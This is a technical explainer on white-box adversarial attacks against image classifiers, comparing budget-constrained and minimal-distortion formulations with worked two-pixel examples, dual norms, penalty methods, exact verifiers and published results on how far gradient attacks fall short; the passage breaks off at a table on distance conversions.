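# Task-specific adversarial attacks on classifiers: loss, gradient, perturbation budget and minimal distortion

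## What a white-box attack on a classifier sets out to do

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or an email, to one of a fixed list of classes. In a white-box attack, someone who can read the model's parameters and compute gradients through it searches for a small change to one input that alters the predicted class. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Evaluators run these attacks to measure robustness, which is how well the model's predictions withstand the worst small change to an input.

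The worst small change can be far more damaging than an ordinary one. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, built an image classifier on top of DINOv2, a publicly available vision network, and tested it on photographs from the PascalVOC collection. It classified 96.3% of the untouched photographs correctly. JPEG compression at quality 50 lowered that to 95.8%, and a vertical flip to 87.9%. A white-box attack lowered it to 0.0%, with changes whose root-mean-square size was about 1% of the brightness range. (Pulfer and colleagues keep the word "robustness" for resistance to compression, flips and the like, and call resistance to attacks "security". Most papers on attacks say "robustness" for that too.)

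### From pixels to a prediction

Many image classifiers have two parts. The backbone turns the image into a list of numbers, its features, and the task head turns the features into the output the task needs. Pulfer and colleagues write the backbone as f_φ and the head as g_θ, so that an image x produces the output c = g_θ(f_φ(x)). Practitioners often download one backbone and fit several heads to it, such as one for classification and one for segmentation, which labels every pixel. An attack that runs through a head is specific to that head's task. When Pulfer and colleagues attacked a segmentation head on a DINOv2 backbone, the accuracy of a classification head on the same backbone fell only to 40.6%.

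A classification head computes one raw score z_j for each class j. This score is the logit, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It keeps the classes in the same order, so the logits and the probabilities give the same prediction.

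For an attacker the useful quantity is the margin, the logit of a chosen class y minus the largest of the other logits:

m = z_y − max_{j≠y} z_j

The margin of class y is its logit minus the largest other logit. With logits 2, 1 and 0, the first class has a margin of 1 and the second has a margin of −1. The margin is positive when the model predicts y and negative when it does not, so an attacker who wants to push an image out of class y only has to bring the margin below zero.

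To decide how to change the input, the attacker uses the input gradient, which is the list of partial derivatives of the margin (or some other function of the output) with respect to each input value. The attacker computes it with backpropagation, the same algorithm that training uses to differentiate a loss with respect to the model's parameters, but holds the parameters fixed and differentiates with respect to the pixels. The gradient of the margin points in the direction in which the margin rises fastest per unit of straight-line distance, so the attacker changes the input in the opposite direction to reduce the margin.

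### A classifier with two inputs

All of this fits into an example small enough to check by hand. Take an image with two pixels, whose brightnesses x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and a classifier that chooses between class A and class B. Let the margin of class A be

m(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.5

and let the attack start from x₀ = (0.5, 0.5), an image whose true class is A. There the margin is 1.5 + 2 − 2.5 = 1. The classifier predicts A, correctly, with a softmax probability of 0.73.

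Because m is linear, its gradient equals the weights (3, 4) everywhere. Suppose the attacker subtracts 0.05 times the gradient from the image. The first pixel drops by 0.15 and the second by 0.20, which gives (0.35, 0.30). The margin is now 1.05 + 1.20 − 2.5 = −0.25, so the classifier predicts B. The straight-line length of the change is 0.25.

The prediction flipped mainly because of the direction of the change. A change of the same length that raises the first pixel by 0.20 and lowers the second by 0.15 leaves the margin at exactly 1, since 3 × 0.20 and 4 × 0.15 cancel. At this length, only directions within about 37 degrees of the attacker's choice flip the prediction, which is roughly a fifth of the circle. A random direction therefore has a reasonable chance of working with two pixels but almost none with a hundred thousand, because a random direction in that many dimensions is almost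 always close to perpendicular to the gradient.

### Two losses and two problems

Pulfer and colleagues define an attack on a task head by two functions. The distance L_x(x; x_o) measures how far a candidate image x lies from the original x_o. The task loss L_c(c; c_o) compares the output c for the candidate with the output c_o for the original, and the attacker wants it low. For classification they set

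L_c = p(c_o | x) − max_{c≠c_o} p(c | x)

which is the margin again, with probabilities in place of logits. In the two-pixel example it starts at 0.46 and ends, after the step against the gradient, at −0.12.

The attacker would like both functions to be small, and they pull against each other. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark that compares over a hundred attack implementations, accordingly describe the search as one problem with two objectives. An actual attack usually puts a limit on one and minimises the other. It also has to return a valid image: a pixel darker than black or brighter than white does not exist, so every value must stay between 0 and 1. Pulfer and colleagues leave this condition out of their formulas and clip the images afterwards, while Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, write it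 into both problems. With that condition in place, and n for the number of pixel values, the two problems are these:

| | Budget-constrained problem | Minimal-distortion problem |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise over x | L_c(g_θ(f_φ(x)); c_o) | L_x(x; x_o) |
| Subject to | L_x(x; x_o) ≤ ε | L_c(g_θ(f_φ(x)); c_o) ≤ τ |
| Valid images | x ∈ [0,1]ⁿ | x ∈ [0,1]ⁿ |
| Chosen in advance | ε, the largest distance allowed | τ, the task loss that counts as success |
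| Name in Liang and colleagues | max-loss form | min-radius form |
| Name in Cinà and colleagues | FixedBudget | MinNorm |

The first of Liang and colleagues' names contains "max" because they maximise a loss that grows as the model's predictions get worse, which is equivalent to minimising the negative of that loss. The threshold τ is usually the value at which the prediction changes. For a margin, that value is 0, where two classes tie, and by the usual convention a tie counts as a success.

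With a budget of ε = 0.25 in straight-line distance, the attacker of the two-pixel classifier may take the whole step to (0.35, 0.30). That step flips the prediction, but a shorter one might too, and the minimal-distortion problem is to find the shortest step that does. *AdversariaLib* (2016), an open-source attack library, includes a similar example on real data, using a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from handwritten 7s. Starting from a 3, gradient descent lowers the classifier's score step by step. The demonstration shows the first image classified as a 7 and another from later in the same descent. The earlier image is roughly what a minimal-distortion attack returns, and the later one is roughly what an attack returns when it uses its whole budget.

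Both problems come in an untargeted and a targeted version. An untargeted attack succeeds with any change of class, while a targeted attack must reach one class chosen by the attacker, so its loss has to push that class's score above all the others. Which version makes sense depends on the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of malware detection, where making a malicious program pass as benign is a serious matter, but making a benign program look malicious may interest nobody. Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, so the smallest untargeted change cannot be larger than the smallest targeted change. With only two classes, the two versions are the same. In older security literature, "targeted" can instead mean that the attacker goes after particular samples or users. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio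 and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, therefore uses "error-specific" for targeted attacks and "error-generic" for untargeted ones.

### The model's own prediction or the true label

Pulfer and colleagues' task loss uses c_o, the class that the model assigned to the original image, as its reference. Most robustness tests, including those of Liang and colleagues and of Cinà and colleagues, use the true label y. The choice makes no difference for an image that the model classifies correctly.

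Whether success is judged by the true label or by the original prediction matters for images that the model already gets wrong, which were 3.7% of the photographs in the PascalVOC test. Suppose the true class of x₀ in the two-pixel example were B. The classifier is then already wrong by the true label, so the smallest change that produces an error is zero. If success instead means changing the original prediction, the attacker still has to cross into class B, and a successful attack produces an image that the classifier gets right. An evaluator who reports the share of unchanged predictions as robust accuracy will therefore miscount these images. It is safer to count them as errors from the start, or to exclude them and say so. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original must be correctly classified, so anyone who compares two published figures should check.

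*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) distinguishes three definitions of a successful attack. Let h(x) be the classifier's prediction for an input x, c(x) the true class of x, and x′ the changed input. An attack can count as successful because h(x′) differs from the original prediction h(x), from the original input's true class c(x), or from the changed input's true class c(x′). Only the last of these guarantees that the classifier has made a mistake on x′. All three agree if the classifier was right about x and the change was too small to alter the true class. Without those assumptions, they can give very different results, as the paper proves for simple logical rules over random strings of bits.

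Evaluators can rarely use c(x′) because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, nobody has labelled the perturbed images. They use the true label of the original image instead and assume the budget is small enough that the label still applies. This seems a safe assumption for photographs when changes are limited to 1% of the brightness range. But if the budget lets the attacker redraw a 3 as a genuine 7, the test would count a correct answer as an error.

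### Two papers of 2013

Researchers with different aims introduced both problems to the neural network literature in the same year. Earlier work had dealt with spam. According to Biggio and Roli, researchers showed from 2004 onwards that a spammer could get past a linear filter by altering a few words, starting with those that had the largest weights. In a linear classifier, these weights are the gradient of the score with respect to the input.

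Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) extended the idea to nonlinear classifiers in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, which first appeared in 2013. Their attacker minimises the classifier's score for the malicious class while staying within a maximum distance of the original sample, which is the budget-constrained problem. They rejected stopping at the decision boundary because a defender could undo such an attack by slightly shifting the decision threshold. Their main application was malware hidden in PDF files, where a valid input can only add content to the original because removing content is not feasible.

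Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) wrote *Intriguing properties of neural networks* to understand what deep networks learn, not to evade a classifier, according to Biggio and Roli. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network misclassify it. They expected to see altered backgrounds or objects, but the changes they found were almost invisible. The paper named the altered images "adversarial examples". To find them, they minimised the straight-line length of the change, subject to the network predicting a chosen class and the pixels staying in [0,1], which is a targeted minimal-distortion problem. On handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hard to read but left accuracy at 51%, while adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced it to zero.

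Liang and colleagues say that the minimal-distortion form came first. That may be true of work on deep networks, but the PDF paper posed the budget form in the same year.

### Why evaluators grant the attacker so much

Carlini and colleagues list three motives for testing against an adversary: a real attacker may exist, a system may need to survive the worst conditions it could meet, and the gap between machine and human performance is much wider under attack than on ordinary test data. The second motive applies even when there is no attacker. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. Random testing would therefore rarely distinguish this system from one that never fails, but a search aimed at the failure might find it.

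Gradients give the search a direction and reduce the computation it needs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. An attacker who can observe only the model's outputs and estimates the gradient by changing one value at a time needs more than 150,000 runs of the model per estimate. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one forward and one backward pass.

Few real attackers have the parameters of the system they attack, although anyone can download most of them if the system uses an open backbone such as DINOv2. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, acknowledges that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, and says the main reason to study them is to test a system against worst-case adversaries. Carlini and colleagues also cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. A fully informed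 attacker could find any input that a less informed one could, so a model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands the others. But an actual attack is a single run of one optimiser, which may miss adversarial examples, as *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) points out. The robustness it measures is therefore an upper bound on the true figure.

A weak attack can make that bound nearly worthless. Biggio and Roli recall a PDF malware detector that Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov published in 2013. When the two tried to evade their own nonlinear classifier, their most aggressive strategy worked on 0.025% of malicious files. They suspected that the nonlinearity protected the detector because an attacker would find it hard to invert. The gradient attack on nonlinear classifiers needed no inversion, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that nonlinear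 PDF detectors were vulnerable.

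## Choosing between the budget-constrained and minimal-distortion problems

An evaluator attacking a classifier has to fix either the distance or the task loss and optimise the other. The two problems give different kinds of evidence because real attacks are inexact. If attacks were exact, the choice would hardly affect the conclusion about robustness, since solving either problem would show whether a successful attack exists within a given budget.

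### How a solution to one problem answers the other

Let v(ε) be the lowest task loss that any valid input within distance ε of the original can reach. With L_c(x) as shorthand for the task loss of the classifier's output on x,

v(ε) = min { L_c(x) : L_x(x; x_o) ≤ ε and x ∈ [0,1]ⁿ }

A perfect solver of the budget-constrained problem would return this value. It never rises as ε grows, because a larger budget allows every input that a smaller one does.

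The minimal distortion d* is the smallest distance at which a valid input has a task loss of τ or less. The two quantities are related by a simple rule:

v(ε) ≤ τ exactly when d* ≤ ε

To prove it, suppose first that v(ε) ≤ τ. Then some valid input within distance ε has a task loss of at most τ, so d* ≤ ε. Now suppose that d* ≤ ε. The input at distance d* is within the budget and has a task loss of at most τ, so v(ε) ≤ τ. The proof counts a tie as a success. If success required a loss strictly below τ, there might be no closest successful input, because successful inputs could lie arbitrarily close to the decision boundary without reaching it. If no valid input has a task loss of at most τ, d* is infinite and v(ε) is above τ for every budget.

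With an exact minimal-distortion solver, the evaluator can therefore answer the yes-or-no question for every budget by comparing d* with ε. An exact budget solver can also find d*, but it needs several runs. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that this can be done by binary search, where each run tests one budget and halves the range that could contain d*. If d* lies between 0 and 1, ten runs locate it to within 0.001.

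The rule holds only if τ is the value at which the prediction changes, as zero is for a margin. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, has no such threshold with three or more classes, so maximising it exactly could still fail to find an adversarial example that exists within the budget.

The two problems also return different inputs. In the two-pixel example, an attacker who uses the whole straight-line budget of 0.25 ends at (0.35, 0.30). The minimal-distortion problem returns (0.38, 0.34), at distance 0.20, where the margin is zero. An evaluator who knows only d* cannot tell how wrong the classifier becomes at larger distances.

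### The exact answer for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, both problems have a one-line solution. The margin is m(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights. Adding a change δ to the original input x₀ makes the margin m(x₀) + w·δ, so the attacker wants w·δ to be as negative as possible for a given size of δ.

Three measures of size are common. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Hölder's inequality limits what a change of a given size can do:

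|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The norm ‖·‖_q is known as the dual norm of ‖·‖_p. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual. For each of these norms some change reaches the limit exactly. Under ℓ∞ the attacker moves every pixel by the full budget, against the sign of its weight. Under ℓ2 the attacker moves straight against the gradient, and under ℓ1 the attacker spends everything on the pixel with the largest weight. If the pixels have room to move, the lowest margin within the budget and the minimal distortion are therefore

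v(ε) = m(x₀) − ε‖w‖_q and d* = m(x₀) / ‖w‖_q

The two-pixel classifier has weights (3, 4) and a starting margin of 1, which gives the following answers:

| Distance | Dual norm of (3, 4) | d* | Nearest input on the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 1/7 ≈ 0.143 | (0.357, 0.357) |
| ℓ2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 1/5 = 0.2 | (0.38, 0.34) |
| ℓ1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | 1/4 = 0.25 | (0.5, 0.25) |

With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, an attack can lower the margin only to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so no attack of that size can succeed. With a budget of 0.2, it can lower the margin to 1 − 1.4 = −0.4. This agrees with the rule from the previous subsection, since 1/7 lies between the two budgets.

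The formulas ignore the valid pixel range, so they can underestimate d* for inputs near the edge of that range. If the input is instead (0.9, 0.1), the margin is 0.6 and the formula gives an ℓ1 distance of 0.6/4 = 0.15, all taken from the second pixel. But that pixel can fall by only 0.1 before it is black. The attacker has to take the rest from the first pixel, which has a smaller weight, so the true minimum is about 0.167.

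With more than two classes, a linear classifier has one boundary between the predicted class y and each other class j. The distance to that boundary is (z_y − z_j) / ‖w_y − w_j‖_q, and d* is the smallest of these distances. The nearest boundary may not belong to the class with the second-largest logit. For example, if that class's logit is 1 below z_y and its weight difference has norm 5, its boundary is 0.2 away. If another class's logit is 2 below z_y but its weight difference has norm 20, its boundary is only 0.1 away.

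### What "dual" means, and what it does not

Papers on attacks sometimes call the two problems duals, in the sense that the objective of one is the constraint of the other. This sense differs from both the dual norm in Hölder's inequality and the Lagrangian dual in optimisation theory. An attacker who takes "dual" in the Lagrangian sense may wrongly assume that there is always a weight c for which the penalised problem, which minimises the distance plus c times the task loss, returns the minimal-distortion answer.

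The Lagrangian dual starts from that penalised problem. For each weight c ≥ 0, let

h(c) = min over valid x of [ L_x(x; x_o) + c (L_c(x) − τ) ]

This value never exceeds d*. The input that attains d* has a task loss of at most τ, so for that input the second term is zero or negative and the bracket is at most d*. The dual problem is to find the c that maximizes h(c). For the linear classifier with ℓ2 distance, the maximum is at c = 1/5, where h(c) is also 1/5, the same as d*. The two values are equal because this problem is convex. Attacks on deep networks are generally not convex, so the dual value can be well below d*.

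Three candidate inputs are enough to show this. Let A be the original, B an input just across the boundary, and C an input slightly further away but deep in the wrong class, with τ = 0:

| Candidate | Distance | Task loss | Distance + 0.3 × loss | Distance + 1 × loss | Distance + 2 × clamped loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | −0.1 | 0.97 | 0.9 | 1 |
| C | 1.2 | −3 | 0.3 | −1.8 | 1.2 |

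B is the minimal-distortion answer, so d* = 1, but B does not solve the penalised problem for any weight c. B has a lower penalised objective than A only when c is above about 0.91, and a lower one than C only when c is below about 0.07. For c below 0.3 the solution is A, the unchanged original, and for c above 0.3 it is C, which overstates the minimal distortion by 20%. The largest value of h(c) is 0.3, where A and C tie, so the dual value is 0.3, compared with a d* of 1.

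C is the best choice because its very low loss outweighs its extra distance. The attacker gains nothing from a loss below zero, since zero already counts as success. Clamping the loss at zero, by replacing L_c with max(L_c, 0), removes C's advantage. The objective is then c for A, 1 for B and 1.2 for C, so B is the best choice for every c above 1. The dual value rises to 1, which closes the gap.

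The attack that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2017 uses a clamped loss of this kind. For an attack aimed at class t, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, write it as

max( max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t, 0 )

and the attack minimises the distance plus c times this loss. The weight still matters. With c below 1 in the three-candidate example, the clamped problem returns A, which is not adversarial at all. Liang and colleagues give the general warning that penalty methods do not guarantee an input that satisfies the original constraint, so in practice the attack has to search for c as well.

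Clamping the margin helps even for the linear classifier. With ℓ2 distance and the clamped margin, every c above 1/5 gives the correct answer, (0.38, 0.34). Without the clamp, any c above 1/5 makes the attack keep moving the input further into class B until at least one pixel reaches zero.

### What a result proves

Carlini and Wagner (2017) distinguish two ways to evaluate a network's robustness: prove a lower bound, or build attacks that demonstrate an upper bound. The lower bound is harder to establish because the evaluator has to rule out every input within some distance, including those that no attack has tried. For an upper bound, anyone can check an adversarial example, however it was found, by running the classifier once, measuring the distance and confirming that the pixels are valid.

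| Result | What follows for d* |
|---|---|
| An attack finds an adversarial example at distance d | d* ≤ d |
| An attack with budget ε finds nothing | Nothing |
| A complete verifier shows that no example exists within ε | d* > ε |
| A verifier gives no definite answer within ε | Nothing about whether d* ≤ ε |
| The margin is m and falls by at most L per unit of distance | d* ≥ m / L |

The second row is easy to misread because an attack can fail even when an adversarial example lies within the budget. Suppose an evaluator attacks the two-pixel classifier with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, but the optimiser takes a single step of 0.1 and stops. The attack fails with the margin still at 0.3, although an adversarial example with a margin of −0.4 lies within the budget. Because optimisers can fail in this way, measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. *Adversarial Frontiers*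 (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) states the corresponding rule for distances, which is that the distance a minimum-norm attack returns is at least as large as the true minimum.

The cheapest lower bound comes from a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, assume that the logit of class k changes by at most L_k per unit of ℓ∞ distance. Within a budget ε, the true class can then lose at most L_y ε and a rival can gain at most L_k ε. If the margin exceeds (L_y + L_k)ε for the rival with the largest constant, no attack within the budget can succeed. Rearranging gives

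d* ≥ m / (L_y + max_k L_k)

For the two-pixel classifier, the margin has an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of 7, and the bound 1/7 equals d*. For deep networks, finding the exact constant is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Using a safe overestimate instead weakens the bound in proportion. If the evaluator knew only that the two-pixel constant was at most 70, the bound would be 1/70.

Verifiers examine the network itself more closely, and Tjeng and colleagues divide them into complete and incomplete ones. An incomplete verifier replaces the set of the network's possible outputs with a larger, simpler set. If the larger set contains no misclassification, the input is robust. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the real network may never produce the misclassified output. A complete verifier works with the exact set and, given enough time, returns either an adversarial example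 or a proof that none exists. This can take a long time, because the problem is NP-hard too. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that verification still requires choosing between approximate bounds and more computation.

Even a proof that no adversarial example exists covers only the model that the verifier analysed. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) demonstrates this with networks built to behave differently on different hardware and software. It starts from a digit classifier trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of 0.1 and constructs versions that respond to rounding errors. One version has an accuracy of 98.11% at one numerical precision and 0.11% at another. State-of-the-art verifiers did not cover all the ways in which such networks could run. The results show that whether an adversarial example exists can depend on how the computer adds numbers,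 although these networks are deliberately malicious and do not show that ordinary proofs are usually wrong.

### How exact solvers work

Many networks consist of linear operations and ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. With each unit fixed as on or off, the whole network would be linear, and a standard linear-programming solver could attack it exactly. Exact attacks are hard because changing the input can switch units on or off.

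Tjeng and colleagues give each undecided unit a variable a that must be 0 or 1. Let s be the unit's input, r its output, and l and u known lower and upper limits on s, with l negative and u positive. The unit then obeys

r ≥ 0, r ≥ s, r ≤ u·a, r ≤ s − l(1 − a)

When a = 1, the second and fourth conditions force r = s, so the unit is on. When a = 0, the first and third force r = 0, so the unit is off. Together with the budget and the valid pixel range, these conditions form a mixed-integer linear program, for which commercial solvers exist. The solver searches the possible settings of the a variables and discards groups of settings when a bound shows that they contain no solution.

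Since k undecided units can have up to 2ᵏ settings, the solver first looks for units that cannot switch within the budget. In one digit classifier with 4,804 units, trained to be easy to certify, about 121 units per image remained undecided at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, and the solver took 3.5 seconds per image. A second network with the same architecture, trained with adversarial examples instead, left about 546 units undecided and took 136 seconds. The running time therefore depends much more on how a network was trained than on its size alone.

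### How far attacks fell short of the exact answer

Two groups used exact solvers in 2017 to measure the errors of gradient attacks, one for each of the two problems.

Carlini, Katz and colleagues studied the minimal-distortion problem on ten images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They attacked each image once for each of the nine wrong digits, making 90 cases. Their network had fewer than 100 hidden units and classified 97% of digits correctly. For each case they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, then used the verifier Reluplex to look for a closer adversarial example, halving the range of possible distances until it was narrower than 0.001.

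Under ℓ∞ distance, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases. In those cases, the average distance was 0.042 for the attack and 0.038 for the exact solution, and the exact search improved on the attack by 11.6% on average. On a second network, trained on adversarial examples, Reluplex finished 81 cases and the average improvement was again 11.6%. Under ℓ1 distance, the average improvement on the second network was 6.3% over 64 finished cases. Only six ℓ1 cases finished on the first network, too few for a conclusion.

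Some errors were much larger than the average. In many cases the exact solution was 30% or 40% closer to the original image than the attack's solution, because the attack had started its descent in the wrong direction and settled in a worse local minimum. Taking random steps before the descent did not help much. A small step towards the exact solution did help, but a real attacker does not know that solution. When the attack did badly on an image for one target class, it also tended to do badly on that image for other classes, so repeating an attack with different targets is a weaker safeguard than it might seem.

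The 11.6% average improvement comes only from cases the verifier finished, which may not be typical. When the researchers included all 90 cases on the first network, the average fell to 6.0%. For unfinished cases, they used the best distance found before time ran out, so the true average improvement over the 90 cases is at least 6.0%.

Exact distances also made it possible to evaluate a defence without relying on any attack. On the 35 cases that finished for both networks, training on adversarial examples raised the average minimal distortion from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. In seven cases, however, it reduced the minimal distortion. The attack's averages on the same 35 cases, 0.042 and 0.18, give a factor of about 4.3. The attack's errors nearly cancelled in this comparison between models, but they may not in others.

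Tjeng and colleagues tested the budget-constrained problem on the whole MNIST test set. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated gradient steps and moves the input back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. For one architecture, trained separately for four ℓ∞ budgets, the exact solver determined for every test image whether any change within the budget would cause a misclassification. In the last column, a vulnerable image is one that the network classifies correctly but misclassifies after some change within the budget. That column is calculated from the other three by subtraction.

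| Budget | Wrong without an attack | Wrong under PGD | Wrong under exact search | Vulnerable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At a budget of 0.1, the PGD estimate of robust accuracy was 95.89% and the true value was 95.62%, a difference that would rarely change a decision. At 0.4, the estimate was 60.78% and the true value was 51.02%. The budget is not the only difference between these results, because they come from different trained networks. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was less successful against the networks trained for larger budgets, even on images with the same minimal distortion.

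They also looked at which images PGD missed when it ran from a single random starting point for each. It nearly always succeeded when d* was small, and its success rate dropped sharply as d* approached the budget. They expected this pattern. When d* is close to ε, adversarial examples are likely to fill only a small part of the permitted region, so few starting points lead PGD to one. This suggests that a defence could look better than it is if its training method left many images with minimal distortions just inside the test budget, where attacks are least reliable.

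In the same experiments, the best certified lower bound under ℓ∞ was less than half the true minimal distortion on small digit classifiers with ordinary training. For one network, the complete verifier ran out of time on about a sixth of the images, so it could only place the error under attack between 14.36% and 30.81%.

These results come from small networks and the attacks of 2017, so an evaluator cannot use the percentages as correction factors for a modern model. Tjeng and colleagues did verify a network with more than 100,000 units, but it misclassified 73% of unaltered images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. The direction of the error does carry over, and so does its unevenness, with estimates nearly right for most inputs and far off for some.

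*Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) later suggests the same on a different task, measuring how strongly pairs of networks can disagree. It compares gradient attacks with a verifier. The attacks scaled better, but in some cases they found less disagreement than the verifier, so the selection procedure kept poor models that verification had removed.

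For large models, researchers commonly use the best result from many attacks in place of the exact answer. Scionis and colleagues run a pool of minimum-norm attacks and take the smallest distance that any of them finds for each image. They call the resulting robustness curve the attack frontier and judge each attack by its gap from that curve. A large gap can reveal a weak attack, but an attack that matches the frontier may still find distances far above d*, since every attack in the pool could have missed the same closer adversarial example.

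### When the margin on the clean image is a guide

Attacking every image to find its minimal distortion d* takes a lot of computation, but the margin, which the classifier already provides, might be enough to rank the images. For a two-class linear classifier, d* is the margin divided by a constant, so both give the same ranking. This may or may not hold for a deep network.

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a model margin-consistent if, for every pair of inputs, the one with the smaller minimal distortion also has the smaller logit margin. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the margin to replace the attack as a detector, meaning that for every budget ε, some cut-off on the margin separates the inputs with d* ≤ ε from the rest.

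They tested 32 robustly trained models, some their own and some trained by others, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each model they computed Kendall's rank correlation between margin and minimal distortion, which is 1 if the two rankings agree on every pair of images and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. The correlation ranged from 0.28 (agreement on about 64% of pairs) to 0.85 (about 92%), and 30 of the models scored 0.68 or higher.

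A model's margin can be a poor substitute for running the attack even when its robust accuracy is high. One of the two exceptions had a robust accuracy of 63.89%, among the highest in the study, but a correlation of only 0.43. With a cut-off that caught 95% of its vulnerable images, the margin also flagged 83% of the images that were not vulnerable, compared with 12% for the best model.

A Lipschitz constant does not guarantee consistency either. Suppose the margin changes by at most 10 per unit of distance. One image could have a minimal distortion of 0.1 and a margin of 0.9, and another a minimal distortion of 0.2 and a margin of 0.5. Both satisfy the limit, but the image with the larger margin has the smaller minimal distortion. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that consistency arises when the backbone roughly preserves relative distances in the directions that lead to the boundary. They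 support this hypothesis with correlations, not a proof.

The study's distances came from FAB, an attack that minimises distance, so they are upper bounds on d*. An image that FAB handled badly would be ranked in the wrong place. The study also provides little evidence about ordinary models, where nearly every image is vulnerable and there is little to rank. Margins cannot be compared directly between models, because multiplying all of a network's logits by ten multiplies its margins by ten without changing any prediction or minimal distortion.

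The margin is more useful for choosing which images to attack for longer or send to a verifier. An evaluator can first check the correlation on a sample of attacked images and, if it is high, choose the images with small margins.

### Which question calls for which problem

The budget-constrained problem suits an evaluator who has a particular ε in mind. For example, the classifier may be required to tolerate changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, or the evaluator may want a figure comparable to a published robust accuracy at 8/255. The attack can then stop on each image at the first success and use the remaining computation on images where it has not yet succeeded. The problem also suits adversarial training, where each training step needs a high-loss input within a fixed distance of the original.

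The budget-constrained problem is also the better choice when the depth of the error matters. An attack that stops at the decision boundary may fail if the threshold shifts, as Biggio and colleagues object. An evaluator can learn how confidently wrong the classifier can become from v(ε), but not from d*.

The minimal-distortion problem suits an evaluator who cannot justify a single ε, or who wants to know which inputs are fragile. Suppose an attack finds distances of 0.05, 0.12, 0.30 and 0.40 for four images that the model classifies correctly. One run per image is then enough to estimate robust accuracy at several budgets: 75% at 0.1, 50% at 0.2 and 25% at 0.35. Liang and colleagues argue that minimal distortion is the better basis for evaluation, and that robust accuracy at a preset budget is often a poor measure because it discards the differences between inputs. Their argument seems right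 when the budget is a convention, but it is less persuasive when the budget comes from a real requirement, since an attack that searches over all distances may do worse at the required one.

Minimal-distortion estimates can give nearly the same robust accuracy as attacks run at a fixed budget. To check their distance estimates, Ngnawé and colleagues counted the correctly classified images whose estimated minimal distortion exceeded 8/255 and compared the result with the robust accuracy that AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, measured at that budget. The two figures differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points for the CIFAR-10 models and 0.48 for the CIFAR-100 models. AutoAttack includes a version of FAB, so the two measurements are not fully independent, and their agreement does not rule out adversarial examples that both missed.

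## Choosing how to measure the change to the input

Both problems require the attacker to choose a distance L_x. The distance determines which changes count as small. It also limits which algorithms the attacker can use, because some distances are much harder to optimise under than others.

### Four distances on pixel values

Let δ be the list of changes to an image's n pixel values. The ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms belong to one family,

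‖δ‖_p = ( Σ_i |δ_i|^p )^(1/p)

with ℓ∞ as the limit for large p. Evaluators also use ℓ0, which counts the values that changed at all. (It is not strictly a norm, because doubling a change does not double its ℓ0 size.) *Adversarial Examples* (2018) equates ℓ0 with the number of altered pixels, but a pixel in a colour image has three values, so two papers can differ by up to a factor of three on the same image.

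On images, the first three distances lead to the same kinds of change as on the linear classifier. ℓ∞ attacks produce faint noise over the whole image, ℓ2 attacks change values in proportion to the gradient, and ℓ1 attacks concentrate on the values with the largest gradients. ℓ0 measures only how many values change, not by how much, so ℓ0 attacks change a few values and may push them all the way to black or white.

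A budget under one distance says little until the evaluator converts it. Suppose an attack changes every value of a colour image by 8/255, a common ℓ∞ budget:

| Distance | 32×32 image (3,072 values) | 224×224 image (150,528 values) |
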